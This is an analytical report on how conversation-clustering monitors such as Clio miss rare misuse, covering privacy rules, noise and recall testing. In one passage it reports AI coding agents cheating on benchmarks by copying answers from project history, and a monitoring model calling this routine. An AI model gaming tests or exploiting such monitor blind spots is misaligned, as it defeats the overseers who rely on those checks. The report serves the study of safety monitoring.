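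The preference for clusters that describe harm applies when the model proposes and merges headings, so the model might add a heading about surveillance. If it doesn't, the monitoring cluster will probably go under web scraping with nine ordinary clusters.

The model then renames the heading, using a stricter prompt than the one for base clusters because the name has to reflect *all* the clusters under the heading, not just most of them. The prompt still includes an instruction to describe harm specifically, but "Monitor people online" fits only one of the ten clusters, while "Build web scraping and data collection tools" fits them all. At the next level up, the heading might be "Develop and debug software". The original name is still at the bottom of the hierarchy, but an analyst would have to open two harmless-sounding headings to find it.

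Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that broad labels can obscure important subtopics. In one of their tests on synthetic conversations, Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

The renaming prompt contains only cluster names, not sizes, so a cluster of 60 conversations counts as much as one of 6,000. This can hide a harm or exaggerate it. For example, if four of the ten clusters under a heading concern exam cheating but are all tiny, the model may mention cheating in the heading even though nearly all the conversations are about ordinary homework.

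The model sees only names at this stage, so it also can't recover a harm that the base label omitted. Raffel and colleagues reduce this problem by giving their model a fresh sample of the original texts whenever it names a merged cluster. But the model still uses only labels and descriptions to decide which clusters to merge, so it could combine a cluster containing an unnamed harm with an ordinary one.

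Tamkin and colleagues manually checked 1,094 assignments to higher-level clusters and found that 97% of the headings were accurate (95% for random conversations and 99% for flagged ones). But "Develop and debug software" would pass this check, since it correctly describes everything beneath it, including the scripts for monitoring one person. Accuracy is therefore a weak test of whether a heading helps an analyst find misuse.

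### Finding the cluster without the headings

Colouring the headings by average concern score would not help much, because a few high scores barely raise the average of a large group, as with the resignation letter. Counting the conversations that score 4 or 5 would make the small cluster easier to notice, as long as the summariser detected the harm.

Analysts can also skip the headings and sort the base clusters directly, but the sorting method affects which clusters they see first. Li (2026), in *Discovery-Oriented Faceting*, ranked the same clusters by size and by how much their embeddings differed from the average of the whole collection. The top five clusters in the two rankings did not overlap at all for patents or for books, and shared two clusters each for government reports and for legislation. Sorting by size would therefore tend to place small, unusual clusters low in the list,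 though most unusual clusters are harmless. The most distinctive patent cluster, for example, was about hygiene products. For a safety team, sorting by the number of high concern scores makes more sense than either ranking.

Clio lets authorised safety staff check a cluster's label by opening representative conversations, but these are unlikely to come from a harmful minority within the cluster. Li's system shows three texts for each top-ranked group: the one closest to the centroid, the one farthest from it and one at the median distance. Safety staff could read the same selection from a cluster, plus the conversation with the highest concern score, to improve their chance of spotting a harm that the label leaves out.

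## What privacy rules remove from view

Privacy rules protect ordinary users, but they also hide some misuse. Even a cluster with an accurate, specific label may never reach outside researchers. In research runs, Anthropic tells the model to leave out names, merges or drops small clusters, deletes clusters that still contain private details, and withholds a few more by hand.

The privacy rules hide much more from outsiders and researchers than from enforcement staff because, according to the 2024 Clio paper, safety runs are exempt from the minimum cluster sizes and the automated privacy check. The paper doesn't say that safety runs also drop the instruction to omit private details, so their summaries may still lack names, but authorised staff can read the flagged conversations themselves. For elections, Anthropic also uses automated classifiers and a threat intelligence team that investigates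 coordinated abuse, and neither has to wait for a cluster to become large enough to publish.

### Names and other identifying details

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, as anything that could identify a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. The model must omit such details from both summaries and labels.

Removing names from summaries has a larger effect than removing them from cluster labels, because the embedding model receives only the summaries. Suppose users in 300 conversations ask for abusive messages about one county election clerk. Without the name, each summary might read "write critical messages about a local official", and k-means would probably group these summaries with complaints about mayors and school boards. An analyst couldn't tell whether the 300 conversations had one target or 300. If the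 model removed the name only from the label, the shared name in the summaries might at least keep the requests in one cluster.

Phishing pages that all imitate one bank would be hard to recognise for the same reason. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy rules may hide some important clusters, including discussions of some public figures and organisations. If taken literally, the ban on proper nouns also removes the name of a spyware product, which could be the most informative word in the conversation.

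Omitting names can make other harms easier to see. If 300 people each want to track a different former partner, their summaries will be more alike without the partners' names, so they are more likely to form one cluster. The rule mainly hides harms that many people direct at a single target.

The automated check can conflict with the instruction to describe harm specifically. "Write false notices about polling places" would presumably pass, but a description that also identified the small town would fail. The check would then delete the whole cluster, and the analyst would learn nothing about the notices. Rewriting the description and checking it again would keep the cluster.

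### Minimum sizes, merging and suppressed counts

A research cluster must include a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of accounts. The conversation minimum removes rare behaviour, and the account minimum removes behaviour that only a few people engage in, however often. If two accounts send 400 requests for fake reviews, the cluster is large but still removed because it has too few accounts.

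These minimums can be harder to meet than the k-means limit on small groups. Under the illustrative formula above, a distinctive group needed about 14 conversations to get its own cluster in Stanford's run. With a minimum of 50, a group of 14 to 49 conversations could form a cluster but not appear in the results under its own name.

Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release, and it warns that the merged clusters can combine distinct activities. For example, 30 conversations about forging absentee ballots and 35 about posters for a student election would each fall below a minimum of 50. Merged, they would pass, perhaps as "Create election-related materials". Merging is better than dropping the conversations because it keeps them in the totals, but it can hide the forgeries that clustering had separated out.

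The minimum number of users also applies to the overlap between two clusters. Suppose a researcher has a cluster of 200 conversations about tracking a partner and wants to know how often Claude helped. If Claude helped in only 12 of them, the system may suppress that count, even though it matters most for safety.

Researchers can sometimes recover a suppressed count when the categories are fixed. In Anthropic's example, 70% of the 100 conversations in a cluster have low user frustration and 29% have medium, so the remaining conversation must have high frustration. This doesn't work for open clusters, because subtracting the published clusters from the total gives the number of missing conversations but not their subject.

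### Election misuse in a sample of 250,000

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) shows how far real misuse can fall below such a minimum. The company used Anthropic Insights to analyse 250,000 conversations. These were a random sample of US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 21 to 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

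| Type of conversation | Share of sample | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Violating Anthropic's election policies | 0.002% | 5 |

The 0.002% must be a share of the whole sample, since 0.002% of the 1,275 election conversations would be far less than one conversation. Five violations would be about one in every 255 election conversations.

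Anthropic may have found fewer than five violations. EconoTimes reports that the 0.01% for voting advice is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That upper limit equals 25 conversations, which fits an observed count of about 15. If Anthropic reported violations in the same way, an upper limit of five fits an observed count of about one. Even if it did find five, the estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0006% to 0.005%.

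Such a small figure probably comes from tallying answers to a fixed question rather than from an open cluster. Anthropic recommends this method for measuring prevalence, but it is very sensitive to errors when cases are this rare. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would add about 25 false violations in this sample, five times the published estimate. If it missed half the real violations, they would appear half as common as they are.

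No plausible open cluster could have shown these violations to an outside researcher. With an illustrative minimum of 50 conversations per cluster, a behaviour has to make up at least 0.02% of the sample, which is ten times the rate of all the election violations combined. To have a 95% chance of reaching 50, it would need a true rate of about 0.025%. The conversations would also all have to be in one cluster, but Anthropic's election rules cover activities as different as voter fraud, deceptive campaigns and interference with voting systems, so the five violations could easily be of five different kinds.

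Interest in the election grew sharply after September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting made up more than 5% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day, about ten times the earlier share. If violations had stayed at one in 255 election conversations, 250,000 conversations from that day would have contained about 49, still just short of the illustrative minimum. The true number may well have been lower, because the extra traffic probably came mostly from voters looking for information, and Anthropic says misuse "remained rare".

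A narrower study could meet the minimum size. A screener would have to read about 49 million US conversations to select 250,000 about elections. At the September rate, about 980 of those 250,000 would be violations, or nearly 200 of each kind if they were split evenly among five kinds of misuse. Minimum sizes are therefore a much greater obstacle in a broad survey of usage than in a study of one risk.

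### What Anthropic withheld by hand

In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster that remained after the automatic steps. They redacted or removed a small share:

| Research team | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the one facet that Anthropic removed completely. Staff checked for quality problems as well as privacy and safety risks, and gave the researchers a brief reason for each redaction. Where clusters described misuse, Anthropic withheld how users got around its safeguards but not what they were trying to do.

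It is reasonable to withhold descriptions of working methods, since they could help other people repeat those methods. But a researcher studying the safeguards might then learn that some users wanted malware without learning whether they split the request into harmless pieces, posed as security testers or used some other approach. This makes it hard to judge whether a later model fixes the weakness.

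The clusters affected by redaction were larger than average in all three studies. In the Stanford study, they held more than twice as many conversations as a typical cluster. These sizes don't show how common attempts to evade the safeguards were, because the totals combine all the reasons for redaction.

Anthropic also has an interest in how its own failures look, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share. The agreements with the researchers limited this conflict of interest by allowing Anthropic to object only on grounds of user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, or research accuracy. Under its privacy guidelines, an unflattering finding is not a privacy harm.

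The percentages probably understate how much the rules removed, because they cover only the manual review. Anthropic gives no matching figures for the clusters that the minimum sizes and the automated check had already removed or merged.

### The plan to raise the minimums

Outside privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in its description, although they identified no users. In response, Anthropic intends to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies and to make descriptions less likely to include such phrases. Leaving them out would protect people who use an unusual tool, but it could also stop a safety researcher from recognising a known hacking tool.

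The next table shows how different minimums would affect a study of 250,000 conversations. The minimums are illustrative, and each conversation is counted as coming from a different account. The last column gives the sample size at which behaviour as rare as the September election violations would, on average, reach the minimum.

| Minimum | Share of 250,000 needed | Sample needed at a rate of 0.002% |
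|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008% | 1 million |
| 50 | 0.02% | 2.5 million |
| 100 | 0.04% | 5 million |
| 500 | 0.2% | 25 million |

Anthropic could offset much of the loss by using larger samples, as long as it also raised the number of clusters. At the 2024 prices in the Clio paper, a run on 2.5 million conversations would cost about $1,200.

A larger sample can't help when few people are involved. If only 30 people use Claude for a particular kind of fraud, even a sample that includes all their conversations will fall short of a 50-account minimum.

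The harms that most need study may have the highest minimum cluster sizes. Anthropic's privacy guidelines set no fixed minimum, because how small is too small depends on the subject. Anthropic considers a cluster of twenty people who like swimming less worrying than a cluster of twenty who want advice on ending a relationship. If Anthropic set minimums by sensitivity, they would be highest for subjects such as self-harm and domestic abuse. A single minimum for all subjects would have to be high enough for those, so it would hide more clusters on other subjects.

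### How Urania adds noise

Clio's privacy rules carry no mathematical guarantee, and Tamkin and colleagues note that one is difficult to apply to free-text descriptions. Google's Urania does offer one, differential privacy. Formally, a random procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one conversation, and for any set of possible outputs *E*,

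Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Apart from a small allowance for exceptions, δ, adding one conversation can make any result at most 11% more likely when ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1.

Liu and colleagues built Urania in five steps:

1. The system summarises and embeds each conversation, as Clio does.
2. A differentially private version of k-means produces the centroids. Each conversation then joins the cluster with the nearest centroid.
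3. The system adds random noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each one from a prepared list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the highest.
5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

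In Clio, privacy depends partly on whether the labelling model follows its instructions. In Urania, the model that writes the description never receives a conversation or a summary, so it has no private text to repeat. Urania's total ε is the sum of the values for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts, plus the value for building the keyword list if that list comes from private conversations.

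### How many topics disappear

Liu and colleagues ran Urania and their simplified, non-private copy of Clio on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They extracted topics from both sets of summaries and measured the share of the Clio copy's topics that Urania also captured.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | None | 0.907 |
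| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

Urania missed about 9% of the topics even without noise, presumably in part because it describes clusters using only keywords. Noise caused most of the loss. At the highest privacy setting, Urania captured fewer than one topic in twelve and produced 300 clusters, down from about 3,700 at the lowest setting.

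Between the very low and low settings, the number of summaries fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation, although they couldn't identify which from their test.

The surviving summaries can be clear and relevant even when most topics are missing, so someone who read only them might not notice the loss. When a language model compared summaries from the two systems, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. The average similarity of Urania's summaries to the nearest non-private summary also hardly changed with the privacy setting. For a safety team, coverage is therefore a more important measure than the quality of the summaries.

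### Why noise costs small groups most

A simple private version of k-means adds noise to the sum of the positions in a cluster, then divides by the number of members. The amount of noise is the same whatever the cluster's size, so it moves the centroid of a 10-member cluster 100 times as far as that of a 1,000-member cluster. Urania's algorithm is more elaborate, but Liu and colleagues report a similar problem. As they tightened privacy, it produced fewer usable centroids and placed many of them poorly, so some had no conversations assigned to them.

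Keyword counts have the same weakness. Because one conversation can add to five counts, Urania uses five times as much noise as it would for a single count. At the high setting, the probability that the noise equals a whole number *z* is proportional to e^(−0.2|*z*|), which gives a standard deviation of about 7.

A keyword that appears in 100 of the sampled conversations will almost certainly survive the added noise, but one that appears in 10 probably won't. If the list contains 200 keywords that match no conversation, about 15 of them will receive a noisy count of 10 or more by chance. The model would then write the description mostly from irrelevant words. At the very low setting, where the standard deviation is about 1.4, the chance that even one unmatched keyword reaches 10 is below 1%.

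Noise can also make false topics appear. If an empty cluster passes the size threshold by chance, Urania gives it random keywords, and the model describes them as though they came from conversations. If the keywords happened to include "weapon" and "school", a safety team could spend time investigating a cluster that contains no conversations.

The keyword list can also make rare misuse harder to see. When Urania builds the list from private conversations, it selects words by a differentially private method that favours common ones. Liu and colleagues also tried a list from WildChat, which avoids that problem but can't include terms newer than the dataset. At the low privacy setting, topic coverage varied from 0.446 to 0.589 depending on the list. Even a good list may not help identify the scraper that follows one person, because the scraper's keywords would probably be "Python", "web scraping"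 and "social media", the same as for many harmless scripts.

Urania's guarantee protects each conversation separately, but many people have several. Liu and colleagues leave protecting a user's whole history as an open problem. If each person could contribute up to 20 conversations, giving that person the same protection through added noise alone would take about 20 times as much noise. At the high setting, the standard deviation of a keyword count would rise from 7 to about 140, enough to hide groups far larger than the one in this example.

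## Tests of the whole pipeline against known or independent data

A harmful conversation can be lost at any step, from sampling to the privacy rules. To measure how these losses combine, testers have to run the whole pipeline on conversations whose subjects they already know. Manual checks of single steps, such as the one that found 96% of Clio's summaries accurate, don't measure the combined loss.

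### The 2024 reconstruction tests

Tamkin and colleagues built two sets of artificial conversations to test the pipeline. They wrote 20 broad ordinary categories by hand, such as "financial planning and investment", and 18 concerning ones, such as "inquiries about illegal drug manufacturing". A "helpful-only" version of Claude divided each category into narrower subjects, such as the S&P 500's performance against other share indexes. Claude then wrote opening messages on each subject, randomly varying the length, tone and language, and continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations and 19,488 concerning ones, spread evenly over 15 languages.

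Clio summarised the conversations and formed its base clusters without help. It then received the true list of broad categories and assigned each base cluster to the best fit. A conversation counted as correct if Clio assigned its cluster to the conversation's true category. Clio scored 94% on the ordinary set, where random guessing would score 5%, and 84% on the concerning set.

Accuracy on the ordinary set ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, so summarising other languages in English seems to reduce Clio's accuracy only slightly. The published breakdown by language doesn't cover the concerning set.

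Tamkin and colleagues suggest three reasons for the ten-point gap between the sets. Claude can be evasive about harmful subjects, which probably made it worse at processing the concerning conversations. It probably also lowered the quality of the conversations Claude wrote. Finally, some of the concerning categories overlap. A conversation about a secret cancer cure, for instance, could belong under either "fringe conspiracy theories" or "pseudoscientific health practices".

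The paper doesn't estimate how much each reason contributed, though they have very different consequences for a safety team. The team can still find a conspiracy theory that Clio files under bad health advice, but it probably won't find a drug recipe that an evasive summary makes sound like chemistry homework. The score doesn't distinguish these errors because all 18 available categories were harmful, so even a conversation summarized as homework would have had to go into one of them.

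The researchers also ran Clio without supplying the categories, which is closer to how an analyst would use it, and compared the results by eye. Most software questions came under one heading about software development, while most literary discussions were split between a heading on literature and one on politics, culture and society. The largest share of the conversations about academic cheating came under "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection", and the next largest under a heading about unethical or falsified research. The groupings are sensible, but the paper gives no overall score for them.

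### Why the scores don't measure recall for rare harms

The test categories were large, averaging about 974 conversations in the ordinary set and 1,083 in the concerning set. Academic cheating, the only category whose exact size the paper states, had 763, or 3.9% of its set. Anthropic put violations of its election policies at 0.002% of US Claude.ai conversations in September 2026. The average category in the ordinary set was about 2,500 times as common. K-means should easily give a group that large several clusters of its own.

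The set of concerning conversations also contained no ordinary ones. The test therefore shows that Clio can usually tell one kind of harm from another, but not whether it would pick out a few conversations from stalkers among thousands from programmers, which is harder.

Supplying the categories made the scored test even easier, because an analyst looking for unexpected misuse has no such list. Clio formed its base clusters without the categories, but it then assigned those clusters to broad headings that already included "questions about dangerous DIY medical procedures".

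Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system handles rare categories. If all 20 ordinary categories were the same size, a system could misplace every conversation in one of them and still score 95%. Clio did not fail this way, since the category sizes it reconstructed were close to the true ones. But if the set had contained 50 conversations about another harm, misplacing all of them would have lowered the score by only a quarter of a percentage point.

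### How to test for rare harms

To measure recall for a rare harm, a tester could add known cases of it to an ordinary sample of, say, 250,000 conversations and run the whole pipeline. Analysts who didn't know about the additions would go through the output as usual and report any misuse they found. Repeating this with 1,000 added conversations, then 300, 100, 30 and 10, would lower the harm's share of the sample from about 0.4% to 0.004% and show the share at which analysts begin to miss it.

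It would also help to record the step at which each harm is missed. Suppose a planted group has a 50% chance of getting its own cluster, such a cluster has a 90% chance of getting a label that names the harm, and an analyst has an 80% chance of noticing the label. The chance of discovery is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%, even though the labels are 90% accurate.

The planted cases would need to vary in difficulty. A hundred near-identical requests for a drug recipe would be easy to find, so the test should also include requests that look routine, such as the one for a scraper that follows one person. People should write the planted cases, because Claude may be unusually good at summarising conversations that Claude wrote. Some runs should contain no planted cases, to show how often analysts report misuse that isn't there.

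Testers would need to plant many different harms to get a useful estimate of recall. If analysts found 10 out of 20 planted harms, the true recall could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. At 100 conversations per harm, all 20 would make up less than 1% of the sample, so one run could include them all. At the 2024 prices, the first run would cost about $120 in model fees. Later runs could reuse the summaries of the ordinary conversations and cost little more than $10 each. The main expense would be the analysts' time.

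Outsiders can't easily plant cases in Claude's real traffic, which Anthropic considers as a possible attack in its privacy threat model. Anthropic publishes the sampling window only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to be picked at random from a very large volume of traffic. But Anthropic could add cases directly to a sample, and outside researchers could run the test on WildChat with a copy of Clio. Neither the Clio paper nor Anthropic's 2026 appendix reports such a test.

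### The closest published tests

Research on other systems suggests that sorting gets worse when categories are unequal in size. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Real-world Scenario*, compared seven methods of sorting short user requests into 150 categories, a quarter of which were new to the system. When the largest category had ten times as many examples as the smallest, every method did worse than with equal categories, by 9 to 18 percentage points. The best method's score fell from 95.6% to 82.4%. The unequal datasets were also smaller overall, which may explain part of the drop, and the methods used an older language model. But ten to one is mild compared with the imbalance in Anthropic's September sample, where conversations about politics and social issues outnumbered election violations by nearly 3,000 to one.

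*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) tests a tool for monitoring AI agents, using a method closer to the planted-case design. The researchers used records of agents working on coding benchmarks, where some of the agents had cheated. On one benchmark, agents could copy the answer from the project's saved history. The researchers wrote strict rules to identify clear cases of cheating, then counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first one.

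Hodoscope summarises each action, embeds the summary and places it on a two-dimensional map. It then compares groups, such as different models on the same benchmark, and directs the reviewer to areas of the map where one group is unusually common. The table shows where the first confirmed case falls in the reading order, on average.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
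| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, fitted to the other groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Cheating made up 1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Comparing groups helped most there, which suggests that safety teams could gain from comparing conversations from before and after a model release, or from new and old accounts. HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks, even though the researchers used the true answers to choose its settings. The results also support summarising before embedding, since the first case on SWE-bench moved from position 3 to 31 when Hodoscope embedded the raw actions instead.

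The test measures only how much a reviewer must read to find one case, not what share of cases or kinds of cheating they would find. The cheating on ImpossibleBench was also about 550 times as common as Anthropic's election violations. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single agent's run may not form a visible cluster.

They also showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching the project's history for the answer, and it described this as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report on the exploit. A model scoring conversations for concern could likewise miss a new kind of misuse.

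Other tests cover parts of the problem. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) checked whether a model could find rare conversations in which users misunderstood what a programming assistant can do. The researchers revised their prompts until the model reliably found all 12 known examples. Because they tuned the prompts on those examples, the result doesn't show how many others the model would find. Even a perfect score on 12 new examples would be compatible with a true recall of about 78%.

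*Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics* (Ebrahimi and Peltonen, 2025) argues that frequent topics crowd out rare ones in both traditional topic models and embedding-based clustering. The paper's method separated topics better than several alternatives on synthetic data, but it needs a list of words related to the rare subject, so someone has to know roughly what to look for. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests summaries of clustered conversations, but it measures leaks of private text, not missed harms.

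Outside researchers have also tested their own versions of Clio. To compare it with Calliope, Cohen and colleagues ran their version on public datasets, which included about 13,000 banking queries labelled with 77 purposes (an average of roughly 170 per purpose), and measured how well the clusters matched the labels. They caution that a good clustering can score badly if the labels sort the data by something else. For example, a system might group film reviews by genre when the labels record whether the reviewer liked the film.

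In another of their tests, a judge sees five conversations from one cluster and one from elsewhere, and has to pick the odd one out. This is a reasonable check on ordinary clusters, but it would rarely reveal a small harmful minority. If 1% of a large cluster is harmful, five conversations drawn from it include a harmful one only about 5% of the time.

The method in *SHIP* seems better suited to safety work. *SHIP* gives a model only a system's published output, asks it questions about the dataset, and compares its answers with the true ones. A safety team could ask whether anyone wanted help tracking a partner, and how many people did. This would measure what a reader can learn from the output, given its labels and omissions.

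### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic (2026) let outside groups design studies of real Claude conversations. In February, it started working with three groups it already knew: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, tried them on WildChat and revised them. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. METR's sample spanned the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage before and after.

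The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft. Anthropic requested some corrections to their descriptions of its method, but the conclusions were the groups' own. Anthropic paid for the runs and later published the aggregated data the groups had received.

In the WildChat trials, the groups could read the conversations and check the model's answers, which they couldn't do with Claude's traffic. Some questions that passed these trials still produced misleading answers on Claude conversations, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat's bias towards casual and creative use. Tamkin and colleagues had found that a large share of WildChat consists of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A question that gets sensible answers about those requests may not work on a long discussion of a legal dispute.

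The descriptions in the Oxford facet that Anthropic withdrew presumably looked odd enough for staff to notice. A subtler error would produce plausible categories, and outside researchers could not detect it. Authorised staff could guard against this by checking each new question on a few hundred real conversations. The Clio paper says a small number of employees may read conversations for limited purposes such as auditing safety infrastructure.

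Checks against known or independent data matter because Anthropic's published accuracy figures don't cover judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which Oxford's study examined. In its early results, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. The link may be real, but a cheerful conversation could also lead the model to rate both Claude and the user favourably, which would create or exaggerate the link.

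Stanford found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. This figure also depends on how accurately the model classifies conversations. If the true share were 45%, and the model correctly identified 95% of those conversations but wrongly included 15% of the rest, the measured share would be 51%.

METR's study, which relied on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI, had a better check. It compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated. This supports using the estimates to rank tasks by length, but it doesn't rule out a consistent bias. If every estimate were double the true time, the correlation would still be perfect, but Claude would seem to save far more time than it does.

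None of the three studies was designed to measure misuse. The pilot shows that outsiders can use Anthropic's tool to study their own questions, but it does not estimate how many harms the tool misses.

### Independent evidence about usage

Outside researchers have long complained that they can't check what AI companies publish about usage. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. The pilot addresses part of this complaint. The researchers chose the questions and interpreted the results, and Anthropic couldn't block findings merely because they were unflattering. But the data still has no independent check, because Anthropic drew the samples, ran the system and removed some clusters, and no outsider compared any label with the conversations behind it.

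*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) describes three ways to give researchers information about how people use AI. Companies can publish reports, which carry little privacy risk but can be opaque and serve the company's interests. They can also give researchers access to their logs, either directly or by running queries for them, as Anthropic did in the pilot. Finally, users can donate their conversations, which doesn't require the company's cooperation if researchers collect them through a browser extension.

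Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing datasets of conversations users agreed to share. According to Guo, it covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, from 2023 to 2025. Its main advantage is the range of models. A company's report normally covers only its own products, so it can't show whether a pattern is unique to them.

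Public conversations are also useful for testing a pipeline, including with planted cases, because researchers can compare the original text with the system's summaries and labels. However, the WildChat trials show that good results may not carry over to a company's own traffic.

Public conversations are much less useful for checking a company's figures. The AI Observatory has an average of about 470 conversations per model, spread over as much as three years, and none from 2026. It is also too small to detect rare harms reliably. At the 0.002% rate that Anthropic gave for election violations, a random sample of 24,521 conversations would have a 39% chance of containing at least one.

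These conversations are also not a random sample. Nicholas notes that people with the interest and technical skill to donate data may not represent users in general. The bias is probably worse for misuse, because someone running a fraud has good reason not to share the evidence. Tamkin and colleagues did find a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content in the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M, but that dataset also has an unusually large number of users testing what models will do. The rate of harmful requests in public data therefore neither confirms nor contradicts a company's low figure.

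An outside auditor could test a company's pipeline on real traffic without reading any user's conversations. The auditor would write a set of harmful conversations and keep them secret until the company had finalized its settings. The company would then add them to a sample of real conversations, run the pipeline and have its analysts report what they found. The auditor would only need to see which planted harms the report included.

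## Audits of whether usage summaries protect users' privacy

A privacy audit checks whether someone who reads the clusters can find a person in them, whereas the tests above check whether a reader can find a harm. Published audits have quite different results, mostly because they assume different attackers. Some assume an attacker who has only the released clusters, while one assumes an attacker who can also add conversations to the data.

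### Anthropic's measurements of Clio

Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate the privacy of raw conversations, summaries and clusters from a Clio run on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person or a few people, and a score of 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community. A score of 3, the lowest acceptable, means the text narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. Every cluster scored 4 or 5.

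The result for clusters is encouraging, but the sample was fairly small. The paper gives the sample size as 5,000 conversations in one place and 25,000 in another. At 100 conversations per cluster, those samples would produce 50 and 250 clusters. If an auditor found no leaks in 50 clusters, the upper limit on the share of clusters that leak would be about 6%, at 95% confidence. With 250 clusters, the limit would be about 1%.

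Clio's final automated check uses the same rating prompt and deletes clusters that score 1 or 2. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 cluster descriptions, and it classified 98% of them correctly. The 607 safe descriptions came from a real run. Models and human annotators made the 630 unsafe ones by inserting fictional private details, such as names and addresses, into safe descriptions. The test therefore measures how well Claude recognises the kinds of detail that the testers thought to insert.

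Claude also writes the summaries and labels. If it doesn't recognise a detail as private, it may leave the detail in the summary, repeat it in the label and then give the label a good score. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be correlated in this way.

### Names that Claude doesn't recognise

Unusual names can cause such correlated failures. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One example is Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. They put the names into short passages, presented each passage as a user's request for a paraphrase, and ran Clio's published summary prompt on the requests.

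Claude left the name in 3.9% of the summaries on average, but in 18.2% when the user's request also contained an ordinary instruction about the wording, because Claude sometimes followed that instruction instead of Clio's. That rate was 35% for names that resemble minerals but under 1% for names that resemble organisations. Common American first names leaked in about 7.6% of cases with or without the extra instruction, mostly because some of them, such as Austin and Virginia, are also places.

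Clio's automated check caught many of these leaks, but it was less reliable for the unusual names. Summaries that leaked a common name scored 1.36 on average, well below the pass mark, while those that leaked a mineral-like name averaged 3.35, which passes. The overall leak rate can therefore be much lower than the rate for some people.

Pham and colleagues also noticed that the published prompt for labelling clusters contains no instruction to omit private details, although the Clio paper describes one. The prompt has a slot for extra requirements, which may have contained that instruction.

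These tests cover individual summaries, which outsiders never receive. A name in one summary would normally disappear when the model writes one label for dozens of conversations. An auditor also has to examine the released clusters to measure the risk to users.

### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic arranged such an audit as an additional check on its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, because it hopes to expand the programme. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters it planned to publish and a *threat model*, which sets out the attackers and harms a system should withstand. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed.

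The threat model covers four harms. An attacker might link a named person to their use of Claude, learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, learn a sensitive fact about a small group, or connect an organisation to something it hasn't made public. The assumed attacker is a "motivated intruder", a term from UK data protection guidance for a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone. This intruder also has the best available AI models.

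According to Anthropic, the testers identified no users and found no breach of the threat model. They linked one cluster to an open-source project, but the company doesn't count this as a breach because many unrelated people use the project and nothing in the cluster identifies any of them. Still, the link shows that distinctive wording can get through the summary, the label, the automated check and a manual review by staff.

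The tests are good evidence that a stranger can't easily identify Claude users from the published clusters, but weaker evidence that nobody can. The testers had no list of real users and their conversations to check their guesses against, so Anthropic can't calculate what share of users a more determined attacker might identify. A user's relative or colleague may also know private facts that a tester can't look up.

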